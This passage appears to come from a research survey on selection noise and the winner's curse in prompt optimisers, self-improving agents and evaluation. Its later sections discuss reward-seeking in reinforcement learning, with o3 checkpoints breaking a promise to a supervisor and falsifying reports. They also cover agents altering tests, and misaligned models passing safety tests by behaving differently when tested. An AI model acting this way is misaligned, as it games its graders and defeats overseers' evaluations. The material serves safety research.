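Hu and Tang ran loops in which Qwen models, mostly with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, improved their own instructions. In each generation, the model read the current instruction, a task description and four questions it had answered wrongly, then wrote four new instructions. The program scored these on the selection set. Under the usual *greedy* rule, the best of the four replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. A run usually had 20 generations.

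The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). The starting instructions were single sentences such as "Classify the question." For each task, Hu and Tang set aside 600 items that no loop used for selection or as examples of failures.

Held-out items can be used to measure the error in the loop's own scores. *Inflation* is one instruction's selection-set score minus its held-out score. *Overstatement* is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out items. Suppose the starting instruction scores 40% on the selection set and 45% on held-out items, and the final one scores 70% and 55%. The final instruction's inflation is 15 points. The gain is 30 points on the selection set and 10 points on held-out items, so the overstatement is 20 points.

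### Luck on both sides of a comparison

A measured gain is the new instruction's score minus the incumbent's, so it includes the luck in both scores. In Hu and Tang's model, the incumbent's luck is part of the shared error, because all four rewrites are compared with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent's score is 5 points too high, this lowers all four measured gains by 5 points, which can prevent the best rewrite from replacing the incumbent. In Hu and Tang's data, the shared error made up about 40 to 56% of the noise variance in measured gains.

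Keeping a rewrite only when it scores higher than the incumbent adds more bias. A single rewrite that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard deviation of the noise will still score higher about 16% of the time. When it does, the noise averages 1.53 standard deviations in its favour, so it appears better by 0.53 standard deviations on average, although it is worse by 1.

Most rewrites were harmful. Hu and Tang scored every candidate from some runs on the 600 held-out items. On TREC, 75 to 100% of first-generation rewrites improved on the one-sentence start. But in later generations, across all tasks, only 4 to 39% improved on their incumbent, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

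To see how much of a winner's lead was real, they split the 600 items into a small mock selection set and a remainder. They picked each generation's best rewrite by its score on the mock set, then measured its lead over the generation's average on both sets. With 16 items in the mock set, only 1 to 51% of the lead measured there was real, depending on the model and task.

For set sizes from 8 to 256, the normal model from "Why the best-scoring candidate is overrated" predicted the real share with an average error of 6.4 percentage points. A normal distribution fits poorly when a few rewrites are disastrous, and the error fell to 3.4 points when Hu and Tang used the actual distribution of effects instead.

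### Results over whole runs

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the main study, which had eight runs per setting. The examples of failures came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows results for greedy loops in percentage points.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Final inflation, 16 items | Final inflation, 256 items |
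|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The drop was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058).

Using more selection items led to better instructions on TREC but no detectable improvement on GSM8K, where the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2. This is plausibly because more accurate scores help only if there are real improvements to find, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points on GSM8K.

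On Banking77 with 16 items, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy stayed about the same. Held-out accuracy had fallen by 5.4 points in three earlier exploratory runs, but this loss did not recur in the eight new runs. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that these loops' scores overstate progress than that the loops reduce held-out accuracy.

Starting from a one-sentence instruction also makes gains unusually easy. With a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the first rewrite produced nearly all of the final improvement. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from a competent instruction that an earlier run had produced. With 16 items, the loop reported average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, it reported gains of 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These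 averages cover eight runs, four of which Hu and Tang added after seeing the first results, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in two published prompt optimisers. GEPA keeps a growing pool of programs, asks a language model to rewrite them based on their failures, and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 first writes a set of instructions, then searches among them. The table gives averages over five runs, in percentage points.

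| Optimiser and task | Validation items | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The larger validation set nearly doubled MIPROv2's real gain on TREC but had no detectable effect on GEPA's. Much of this difference comes from the evaluation budgets. Each GEPA run could score 2,250 answers, which was enough to collect 91 candidate programs with 16 validation items but only 9 with 256, so the smaller set gave less accurate scores but about ten times as many candidates. MIPROv2 searched nearly the same instructions with either set and ran each of its 24 trials on the whole set, so the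 larger set used sixteen times as many evaluations.

A 16-item set also allows only 17 different scores, which makes ties common. In three of MIPROv2's ten runs with 16 items, between six and nine candidates tied for first place. The optimiser kept the first of them, the program it had started with.

These figures are for the validation scores that the optimisers use to choose a winner. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so the table doesn't imply that they are inflated.

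### Lock-in

When luck inflates the incumbent's score, every later candidate has a higher score to beat. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. Like the remembered scores in "Whether to measure candidates again", it can block harmful rewrites as well as real improvements. A rewrite that gives the same lucky answers as the incumbent shares its advantage, so the inflated score is easier for that rewrite to beat than it looks.

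Several patterns in the runs fit this account. With 16 items, the incumbent's inflation, measured relative to that of the starting instruction, averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 in generations 11 to 20. For replacements in the first generation, the measured gain exceeded the true gain by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 the model predicted. When the loop replaced an incumbent it had already selected on the same items, the excess was 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted by the model for fresh items. A smaller excess would be expected if part of the new winner's luck only replaced the old incumbent's.

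In loops with 256 items, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the selection set also fell, from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20. On held-out items, 16% of these late rewrites scored higher than the incumbent. The loop may have rejected many real improvements, but many of these gains may also be noise, since nearly all were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out comparison.

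None of this establishes that the incumbent's luck slowed the loops' improvement. In later generations, the incumbent is also often truly better than in earlier ones, and good rewrites are harder to find. Hu and Tang didn't vary the incumbent's luck while keeping everything else the same.

The experiment closest to a direct test used new selection items in every generation, in one TREC setting. The loops with new items made 33 replacements instead of 16 but gained less, 14.4 held-out points against 21.3. This is consistent with lock-in protecting a loop from harmful changes, but the runs with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from, and there were only three runs. A direct test would start many copies of a loop from the same incumbent with a score inflated by luck, and correct that score in half of them.

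### The case for stricter acceptance rules

If greedy loops accept so many lucky rewrites, an obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting one. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) argues that developers have put nearly all their effort into writing better changes rather than deciding which to keep.

PACE compares the new version with the incumbent on the same items and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. The test works like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of its current wealth on the new version at each remaining item. Wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if the new version is right and by 0.5 if the incumbent is. PACE accepts the change once wealth reaches 20.

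If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however long the test runs, so the program can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. But the guarantee applies to each decision separately, so a run that tests 100 useless changes could still accept five of them on average.

ZayxShawn tested PACE with 40 items for selection and 120 others for checking. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it greatly improved the score. The greedy rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of these did not improve results on the checking items. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. Both rules gained 57 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy rule 54, but the greedy results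 varied so much over five runs that ZayxShawn does not claim a higher average for PACE.

In a second experiment, the models sampled their answers at random and no large improvement was available. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one change per run and left accuracy roughly unchanged.

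Many of the greedy rule's mistakes in this experiment were harmless, because ZayxShawn counts a change as false even if accuracy stays the same. All of the 3-billion-parameter model's changes were false by this standard, yet its average accuracy did not fall. Unneeded changes still take compute and make a system harder to keep track of.

### Why stricter rules did not improve whole runs

Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs compared the greedy rule with three stricter ones:

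- A significance test accepts a rewrite only if its lead over the incumbent passes at the 5% level.
- *Select-then-confirm* picks the best rewrite on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- A *Bayes gate* uses an earlier pilot run to estimate how often rewrites help, shrinks the measured gains accordingly, and accepts a rewrite only if its expected true gain is positive.

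None of the alternative rules reliably beat the greedy rule. With 16 items, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points lower than the greedy rule on held-out accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 higher. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, with a standard error of 1.2. The significance test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points lower in the two TREC settings.

The significance test accepted too few changes. Over 32 runs with 16 items, the greedy rule accepted 69 rewrites, of which 19 lowered held-out accuracy, while the significance test accepted three. The test avoided the harmful rewrites but also rejected most of the improvements, and the gains it missed were larger than the losses it avoided.

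The same kind of rule looked better when Hu and Tang tested one decision at a time on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayes gate did 0.77 points better than the greedy rule in the settings where both could run. This advantage may disappear in whole runs because lock-in, which doesn't occur in a test on fresh items, already makes the greedy rule conservative.

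The pre-registered runs did not test PACE itself, so their negative result doesn't refute it directly. PACE accepts a rewrite only if it gets at least eight more items right than the incumbent, which is half of a 16-item set. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, a related betting test accepted no rewrites with 16 items and the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It therefore avoided the greedy rule's 5.4-point loss on Banking77 but missed its 15.8-point gain on TREC. With 64 items on TREC, the betting test gained 16.0 points and the greedy rule gained 17.8.

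The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In ZayxShawn's main experiments, there was either one very large improvement to find or no large one, and a strict test handles both cases well. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller improvement, the greedy rule gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. A strict rule makes most sense when good changes are rare and accepting a bad one does serious harm. If moderate improvements are common and the selection set is small, a strict rule can lose more by rejecting good changes than it gains by rejecting bad ones.

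### Other self-improving systems

Hu and Tang studied only instructions, but some systems rewrite an agent's whole *harness*, the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that earlier work often reported a harness's success on the same tasks used to search for it.

They split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. Across three models, the average success rate on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% with both the original harness and the evolved one. With so few tasks and two runs per model, a real gain of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

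Wang and colleagues also compared harness evolution with attempting each task five times. When the program could use the benchmark's own tests to pick a successful attempt, repeated attempts solved 82.0% of tasks, while the evolved harness solved 69.7% on a typical attempt. When a search reports its best result after many attempts, much of its success may therefore come from the number of attempts.

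Changing the harness was much more useful in long games with unfamiliar rules. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of such games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could revise its harness while playing and 43.3 when it could revise only its approach. The aim was to do well at each game, so it didn't matter if a harness suited only that game.

Luck can also build up in systems without selection, such as agents that write notes after each task and consult them later. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran two note-taking methods three times each on web-browsing tasks. The better one raised the success rate on the benchmark WebArena by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). When they shuffled the tasks, which normally run roughly from easy to hard, the same method did 4.5 points worse than an agent without notes.

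In 17 of 24 comparisons, results also varied more between runs with notes than between runs without them. Ye and colleagues explain that early chance results affect the notes, which then affect later tasks. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, but they show that a single run is a poor basis for claiming a gain of one or two points.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on its own answers and put an untrained copy through the same evaluations, a control that would suit many such studies. When they compared single answers to 200 maths problems, the untrained copy seemed to have learned six problems and forgotten nine. Most of these changes arose because the server processed many requests at once. Sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

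The control also showed a winner's curse in reverse. Researchers sometimes select the problems that a model failed in every attempt and count how many it solves after training. But the model failed some of those problems only by chance and may solve them later without any training. The untrained copy solved 7 of the 25 competition problems that it had failed 128 times in a row. Xu and colleagues therefore pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model. Against that baseline, training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of 22 rarely solved problems, while three forms of self-training improved results on at most two.

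### Research agents on MLE-bench

Agents that do machine learning research face the same problem on a larger scale. MLE-bench tests them on past Kaggle competitions, where an agent may write and score many programs before submitting one. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Toledo and colleagues (2025) selected submissions by test score instead of validation score, the share of runs that earned a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points.

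The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what better selection could achieve. No real agent can see the test scores, and the highest test score is partly due to luck, so some of those points also come from the winner's curse.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues give several reasons why validation scores mislead these agents. Bugs can inflate a score, agents that report their own results can game the score, and a random split of the data can favour a weak program. Their system, AIRA2, fixes the split once and hides the labels from the agents. It uses one tenth of the labelled data to guide the search and another tenth only to choose the final program.

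With these changes and several others, the average percentile on the Kaggle leaderboards kept rising with longer searches, from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, not memorised data, caused what earlier researchers called overfitting.

### Correcting the reported score

A loop can report its progress honestly even if nobody knows how to improve its choices. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN that starts after the search has ended:

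1. It freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of items that the search did not use.
2. It splits the pool in half at random and scores the shortlist on the first half. Better candidates get more weight.
3. It calculates the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second half.
4. It repeats this for ten splits, averages the results and estimates the uncertainty from the variation between items.

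Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions with two search methods and eleven models. The top score on the pool averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it.

Much of that difference, however, comes from comparing the winner with something close to an average, rather than from a winner's curse. With the default settings, a candidate whose accuracy is 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference value is close to the shortlist's plain average, and a winner can truly be better than that. Zhang and colleagues also report a simpler method, which picks the winner on one half of the pool and scores it on the other, again over ten splits. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the top score, which suggests that selection inflated the top score by less than a point. SIREN is suited to estimating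 how a weighted shortlist would perform, but anyone who will deploy the single winner needs a held-out score for that winner.

### An audit on 64 unused items

Hu and Tang tested such a held-out score. They scored the starting instruction and the incumbent from near the end of each run on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 items uses for its candidates.

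| Estimate of the gain, loops with 16 items | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own selection-set score | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same, shrunk using the loop's own data | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 unused items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 unused items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, and all figures are in percentage points. Shrinkage removed most of the average bias, but in some settings its estimates were still as much as 8.5 points too low or 5.8 points too high on average. It cannot detect the error that all candidates share on a reused validation set.

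The audit removes the average bias because luck on the old items has no effect on the new ones. A single audit is still imprecise because it uses only 64 items. If exactly one of the two instructions produces a correct answer on a fifth of the items, the standard error of the measured gain is about √(0.2/64), or 5.6 points. That is almost as large as the average true gain in these runs, 6.2 points. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 500 items.

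An audit can therefore expose a reported gain of 25 points as mostly luck, but it can't show whether a 3-point gain is real.

### The reusable holdout

Fresh validation items are scarce, so researchers have looked for safe ways to reuse old ones. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed the *reusable holdout*. A search can overfit a held-out set only through the information it receives about that set, so the set stays useful for longer if each evaluation reveals very little.

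Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a simple version of the theory. Suppose the feedback from n items can take only M different forms over the whole search, so that the search can end with at most M different models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of every one of these models is within

√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

of its true accuracy. The M models are like M candidates in an ordinary selection, and the possible error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of M.

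In the experiments, AI agents developed models for eight tasks and learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. This one-bit feedback worked at least as well as full scores. For 50 models and 5,000 items, the formula bounds the error at 4.7 points with 95% confidence, even at the seventh improvement.

The guarantee is of little use for small sets. Under the same conditions, the limit would be 21 points with 256 items and 83 points with 16. Hu and Tang's pre-registered loops already revealed little about the selection set, which affected the next round only by determining which rewrite, if any, won. Even so, their final scores with 16 items were 13 to 20 points too high.

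## Selection aimed at a measured proxy

An audit on unused items removes the effect of luck on the old items, but it usually measures candidates the same way the search did. Suppose a program grades written answers and gives extra marks for length. A candidate that pads its answers will score well on the selection set and just as well on new items. The grade is a *proxy*, a quantity researchers measure in place of the one they want. True quality here is the average mark that careful experts would give.

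### Three parts of a proxy score

A proxy score has three parts:

score = true quality + stable error + fresh noise.

*Stable error* is the part of a score that recurs at every measurement but doesn't reflect true quality, such as the extra marks for padding. Copies can inherit it. *Fresh noise* takes a new random value at each measurement. Item error acts as stable error while a search reuses the same items, and becomes fresh noise if the search draws new ones. A flaw in the grading itself remains when the items change, so it would not show up in the overstatement that Hu and Tang measured on held-out items.

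Suppose the three parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4, 1 and 4. The scores then have a standard deviation of √9 = 3 points, and the best of ten candidates leads the average by 1.54 × 3, or about 4.6 points. Each part contributes to the lead in proportion to its variance.

| Measurements of each candidate | Lead | True quality | Stable error | Fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
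| One | 4.6 | 2.05 | 0.5 | 2.05 |
| Unlimited | 3.4 | 2.75 | 0.7 | 0 |

If the researcher retests the winner in the first row, the 2.05 points of noise disappear on average. The other 2.6 points remain at every retest, although a fifth of them are stable error.

Noise weakens selection on true quality and on stable error equally. A candidate that gains a point by being better has the same chance of winning as one that gains a point by padding, however noisy the scores are. The ratio of true gain to stable error is therefore 4 to 1 in both rows.

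### What aging and re-evaluation favour

Aging keeps a design only if its retrained descendants keep scoring well, and re-evaluation gives every candidate new chances to lose a lucky score. Both methods favour designs that score well repeatedly, including those that reliably do so without being good. In the example, unlimited measurement raises both the true gain and the stable error by about a third.

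Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the stable error does. Padding mostly wastes the reader's time, so more accurate selection is still worthwhile. A coding agent that learns to pass tests by altering them could do more damage. If each point of stable error did more harm than four points of true quality did good, picking the top scorer would be worse than picking at random, and more precise scores would increase the loss.

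### When the ratio worsens over generations

The 4-to-1 ratio lasts only if mutation keeps producing true improvements and stable errors in the same proportion. True improvements often become harder to find as a search progresses, while a flawed grader may stay just as easy to exploit. In the table below, the best of ten candidates becomes the only parent of the next generation. Each generation, mutation restores the variance of stable error to 1, while the variance of true quality halves and the noise variance stays at 4.

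| Generation | Variance of true quality | True gain | Added stable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.05 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

By the fifth generation, the ratio is 1 to 4. The proxy score still rises by 0.84 points on remeasurement, so a researcher who watches only the proxy sees slower but continuing progress.

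Trade-offs can make selection lower true quality. If padding displaces useful content, candidates with more stable error tend to have lower true quality. The true gain from selection is proportional to the variance of true quality plus its covariance with the stable error, so the gain is negative when the covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance. If true quality has a variance of 4, stable error has a variance of 9, their correlation is −0.8 and there is no noise, the highest-scoring of ten candidates scores 2.8 points above average, but its true quality is 0.7 points below average.

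### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is usually quoted in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing a high proxy score also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The winner's curse is of this kind, and so is the constant 4-to-1 ratio.
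- In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme scores. A search may reach a region where real improvements have run out and only exploits still raise the score.
- In *causal* Goodhart, somebody raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Long answers may be better on average because careful writers explain more, but padding an answer doesn't make it careful.
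- In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with its own aims exploits the proxy, as a student does who memorises a leaked exam.

Measuring again removes only the part of the regressional effect that comes from fresh noise.

### When strong selection brings no true gain

If errors are normal and independent of true quality, stricter selection on the proxy always brings some further gain in true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely if the error is *heavy-tailed*, with extreme errors much more common than under a normal distribution.

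They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error, and keep only outcomes with U of at least t. Their theorem says that, as t grows, the average V of what remains falls back to the average V of the whole population. It requires three things besides a finite average for V:

- X and V are independent.
- X is *subexponential*: the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as one error does. A very large sum then nearly always comes from one extreme error.
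- Very high values of V are sufficiently rarer than equally high values of X. Formally, for some p > 1, t^p × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) approaches zero.

In a made-up example, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and there is no fresh noise. Stable error is zero for 99% of candidates. For the other 1%, it exceeds x points with probability 1/x², for any x of at least 1. The table shows scores and true quality relative to the average true quality of all candidates.

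| Minimum score | Candidates that pass | Their average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 41 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 1 in 540 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1 in 8,600 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |

Selection works well until scores get very high. A score of 6 usually indicates a very good candidate, but a score of 10 is five standard deviations of true quality above average, so it is far more likely to come from a large error than from exceptional quality. A search over 20,000 candidates would probably find one with such a score.

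The opposite result holds if the errors have light enough tails. If the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t, as it does for normal errors, then the average V grows without limit as t rises. This theorem also requires independence, and V must have no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues show why the error must be independent of V with an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of V and has no heavy tails, yet strict enough selection again brings no gain. Only mediocre outcomes have any error, so they supply nearly all of the highest scores.

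It is unclear how often real proxies have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, which are networks that grade a language model's answers. One reward model's scores looked roughly normal across 16,000 texts written by another language model. That suggests light-tailed errors, but the test didn't measure the errors themselves. They also note that in earlier experiments with small reward models, true performance fell as training raised the reward. They think this is likely because error and true value are not independent.

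The same failure can happen with accuracy scores, even though they can't exceed 100% and so don't have heavy tails in the strict sense. If a bug lets some candidates score 100% and no candidate can pass 90% without it, every candidate above 90% uses the bug.

### Can noisy selection favour a subtle bad trait?

These results matter for AI risk because developers select models by their scores, and some undesirable traits, such as a tendency to deceive graders, may raise scores slightly. People draw opposite conclusions about this risk from the noise in the scores.

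One argument is that noisy selection can't detect small effects, so it exerts little pressure towards subtle bad traits. Population genetics has a similar result about *genetic drift*, the random change in how common a gene is due to chance differences in who reproduces. In a small population, drift can outweigh weak selection.

The Moran model, a standard model of drift, shows how small an advantage must be for this to happen. One member of the population reproduces at each step and a random member dies. If a single member of a population of N has a variant that makes it reproduce r times as fast as the others, the chance that the variant eventually takes over is

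(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

A trait that gives no advantage has a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N candidates. Suppose a search has 100 candidates that are equal apart from the trait, chooses parents by tournaments of two, and removes candidates regardless of score. Each score comes from 100 new items and has 4.6 points of noise. A trait that adds 0.01 points then has about a 1.1% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a trait that adds nothing. The chance is 1.7% for a trait that adds 0.1 points and 11% for one that adds a full point.

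The smallest effect that selection can reliably act on depends on population size. Drift dominates when r − 1 is below roughly 1/N, which in this search means a trait worth less than about 0.08 points. With five candidates, the threshold is about 1.6 points, so a developer who trains five models and keeps the best exerts almost no selection pressure on a trait that changes the score by a tenth of a point.

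But noise that makes selection too weak to favour a subtle bad trait also makes it too weak to remove one. A trait with no effect on scores spreads to the whole population with a probability equal to its current share. If 30% of the candidates already have a bad trait of this kind, drift alone gives it a 30% chance of spreading to all of them.

### Small advantages across many tests

The opposing argument is that small advantages add up if the same trait helps on many tests. Averaging over many independent tests reduces the noise but doesn't shrink the trait's advantage. If two candidates are equal except that one has a trait worth 0.1 points on every test, and each test has 4.6 points of noise, the one with the trait scores higher 50.6% of the time on a single test, 56% over 100 tests and 94% over 10,000.

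A trick that helps on only one of those 10,000 tests has almost no effect on the average. Varied testing therefore favours traits that help on many tests. Many of these traits are desirable, such as careful reading, but working out what the grader rewards and supplying it also raises scores wherever there is a grader.

Selection can act on the behaviour of copies of a single model as well as on separately trained models. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many instances of one model and carry forward those whose actions earned a reward. If an automated scorer checks only whether an instance finished its task, an instance that finishes by breaking a rule still earns a reward. This scoring error is stable across rounds.

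### Reward-seeking in reinforcement learning

The best evidence on such traits comes from reinforcement learning, not evolutionary search. Reinforcement learning adjusts one model's weights to make its better-scoring attempts more likely. It has no population of separate candidates, but behaviours compete in a similar way, and much of the noise averages out over many attempts.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied what they call *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that does what its developers want. To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing tasks while the leadership of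 OpenAI, the model's developer, wants honesty, and the other read the reverse. They then measured how much the copies' behaviour differed.

They first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations.

They then applied it to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then needed that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

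| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points, and it also grew in a second honesty task, about falsifying reports. A larger set of tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much smaller changes.

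Højmark and colleagues examined whether later checkpoints just remember the invented documents better, along with other alternatives, and found none sufficient to explain the trend. However, all four checkpoints come from one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce a measurable increase in reward-seeking. The two results don't show whether the difference comes from the amount of training, its variety or the model.

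*Physics of RL*, a blog post, proposes a simple mathematical model in which an initially rarer tendency to think about reward can still dominate after training if the training environments are diverse enough. A commenter adds that reward-seeking must also transfer between environments more easily than the model being trained can learn the skills specific to each one. Another commenter points out that arithmetic also transfers well and isn't reward-seeking, so generality alone doesn't show that a trait is bad.

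Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers verified it across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

Measurements from training runs suggest that selection in reinforcement learning is often strong enough to predict. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to forecast how behaviours change, based on how common each behaviour is before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward function. In a related equation, reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of rewards within a group of attempts. The breeder's equation has the same form when there is no noise. After fitting one constant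 on a single run, the developers predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains.

A behaviour's starting frequency matters less than one might expect. In the simplest model of selection, a constant advantage multiplies a behaviour's odds by the same factor at each step, so growing from 1 in 10,000 attempts to half of them takes only about twice as long as growing from 1 in 100. But selection can't make a behaviour more common if it never occurs, and a rare one may be lost by chance at first.

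The o3 results fit the argument that general traits accumulate, but they don't refute the argument from drift, which concerns a different kind of selection. A long reinforcement learning run can involve far more graded attempts than the number of finished models a developer can choose from. An evolutionary search lies between the two, and how strongly it selects for a subtle trait depends on its population size, the noise in its scores and the number of tests on which the trait helps.

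### Passing a safety test by luck or by stable error

Developers can also select models with a safety test, but a bad model can pass by luck. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations and must behave well in all 20 runs of a test to pass. It will pass about 12% of the time. If a developer tests ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is 73%. More runs make this much less likely. The same model would pass a test of 100 runs less than once in 30,000 tries.

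Repeating a test doesn't help if a model passes because it behaves differently during tests. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A similar model that expects an honesty test to reward honesty may do well every time, and its results would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it expects a different reward.

How much repeating a test helps depends on how much of its error is luck and how much is stable. The numbers in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, can illustrate this. A developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an *aligned* model, one that behaves as its developers intend. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a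 50% chance of being aligned.

The post doesn't say why some misaligned models pass. The table compares three possibilities, assuming that aligned models fail only by luck. In the middle row, 5% of misaligned models always pass and the rest sometimes pass by luck, so the total pass rate for misaligned models is again 10%.

| Why misaligned models pass | Aligned after one pass | Aligned after two passes out of two | Aligned after passing most of many repeats |
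|---|---|---|---|
| Luck only | 50% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| Half luck, half stable error | 50% | 63% | 69% |
| Stable error only | 50% | 47% | 53% |

One round of testing can't distinguish the three rows. Retesting the models that passed shows how much was luck, since lucky models will start to fail. Finding the stable errors requires a different kind of test. The post suggests combining several independent detectors. Two tests with unrelated errors would reach the 90% in the first row, but tests that err on the same models would add much less.

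### Rejecting models compared with training on the test

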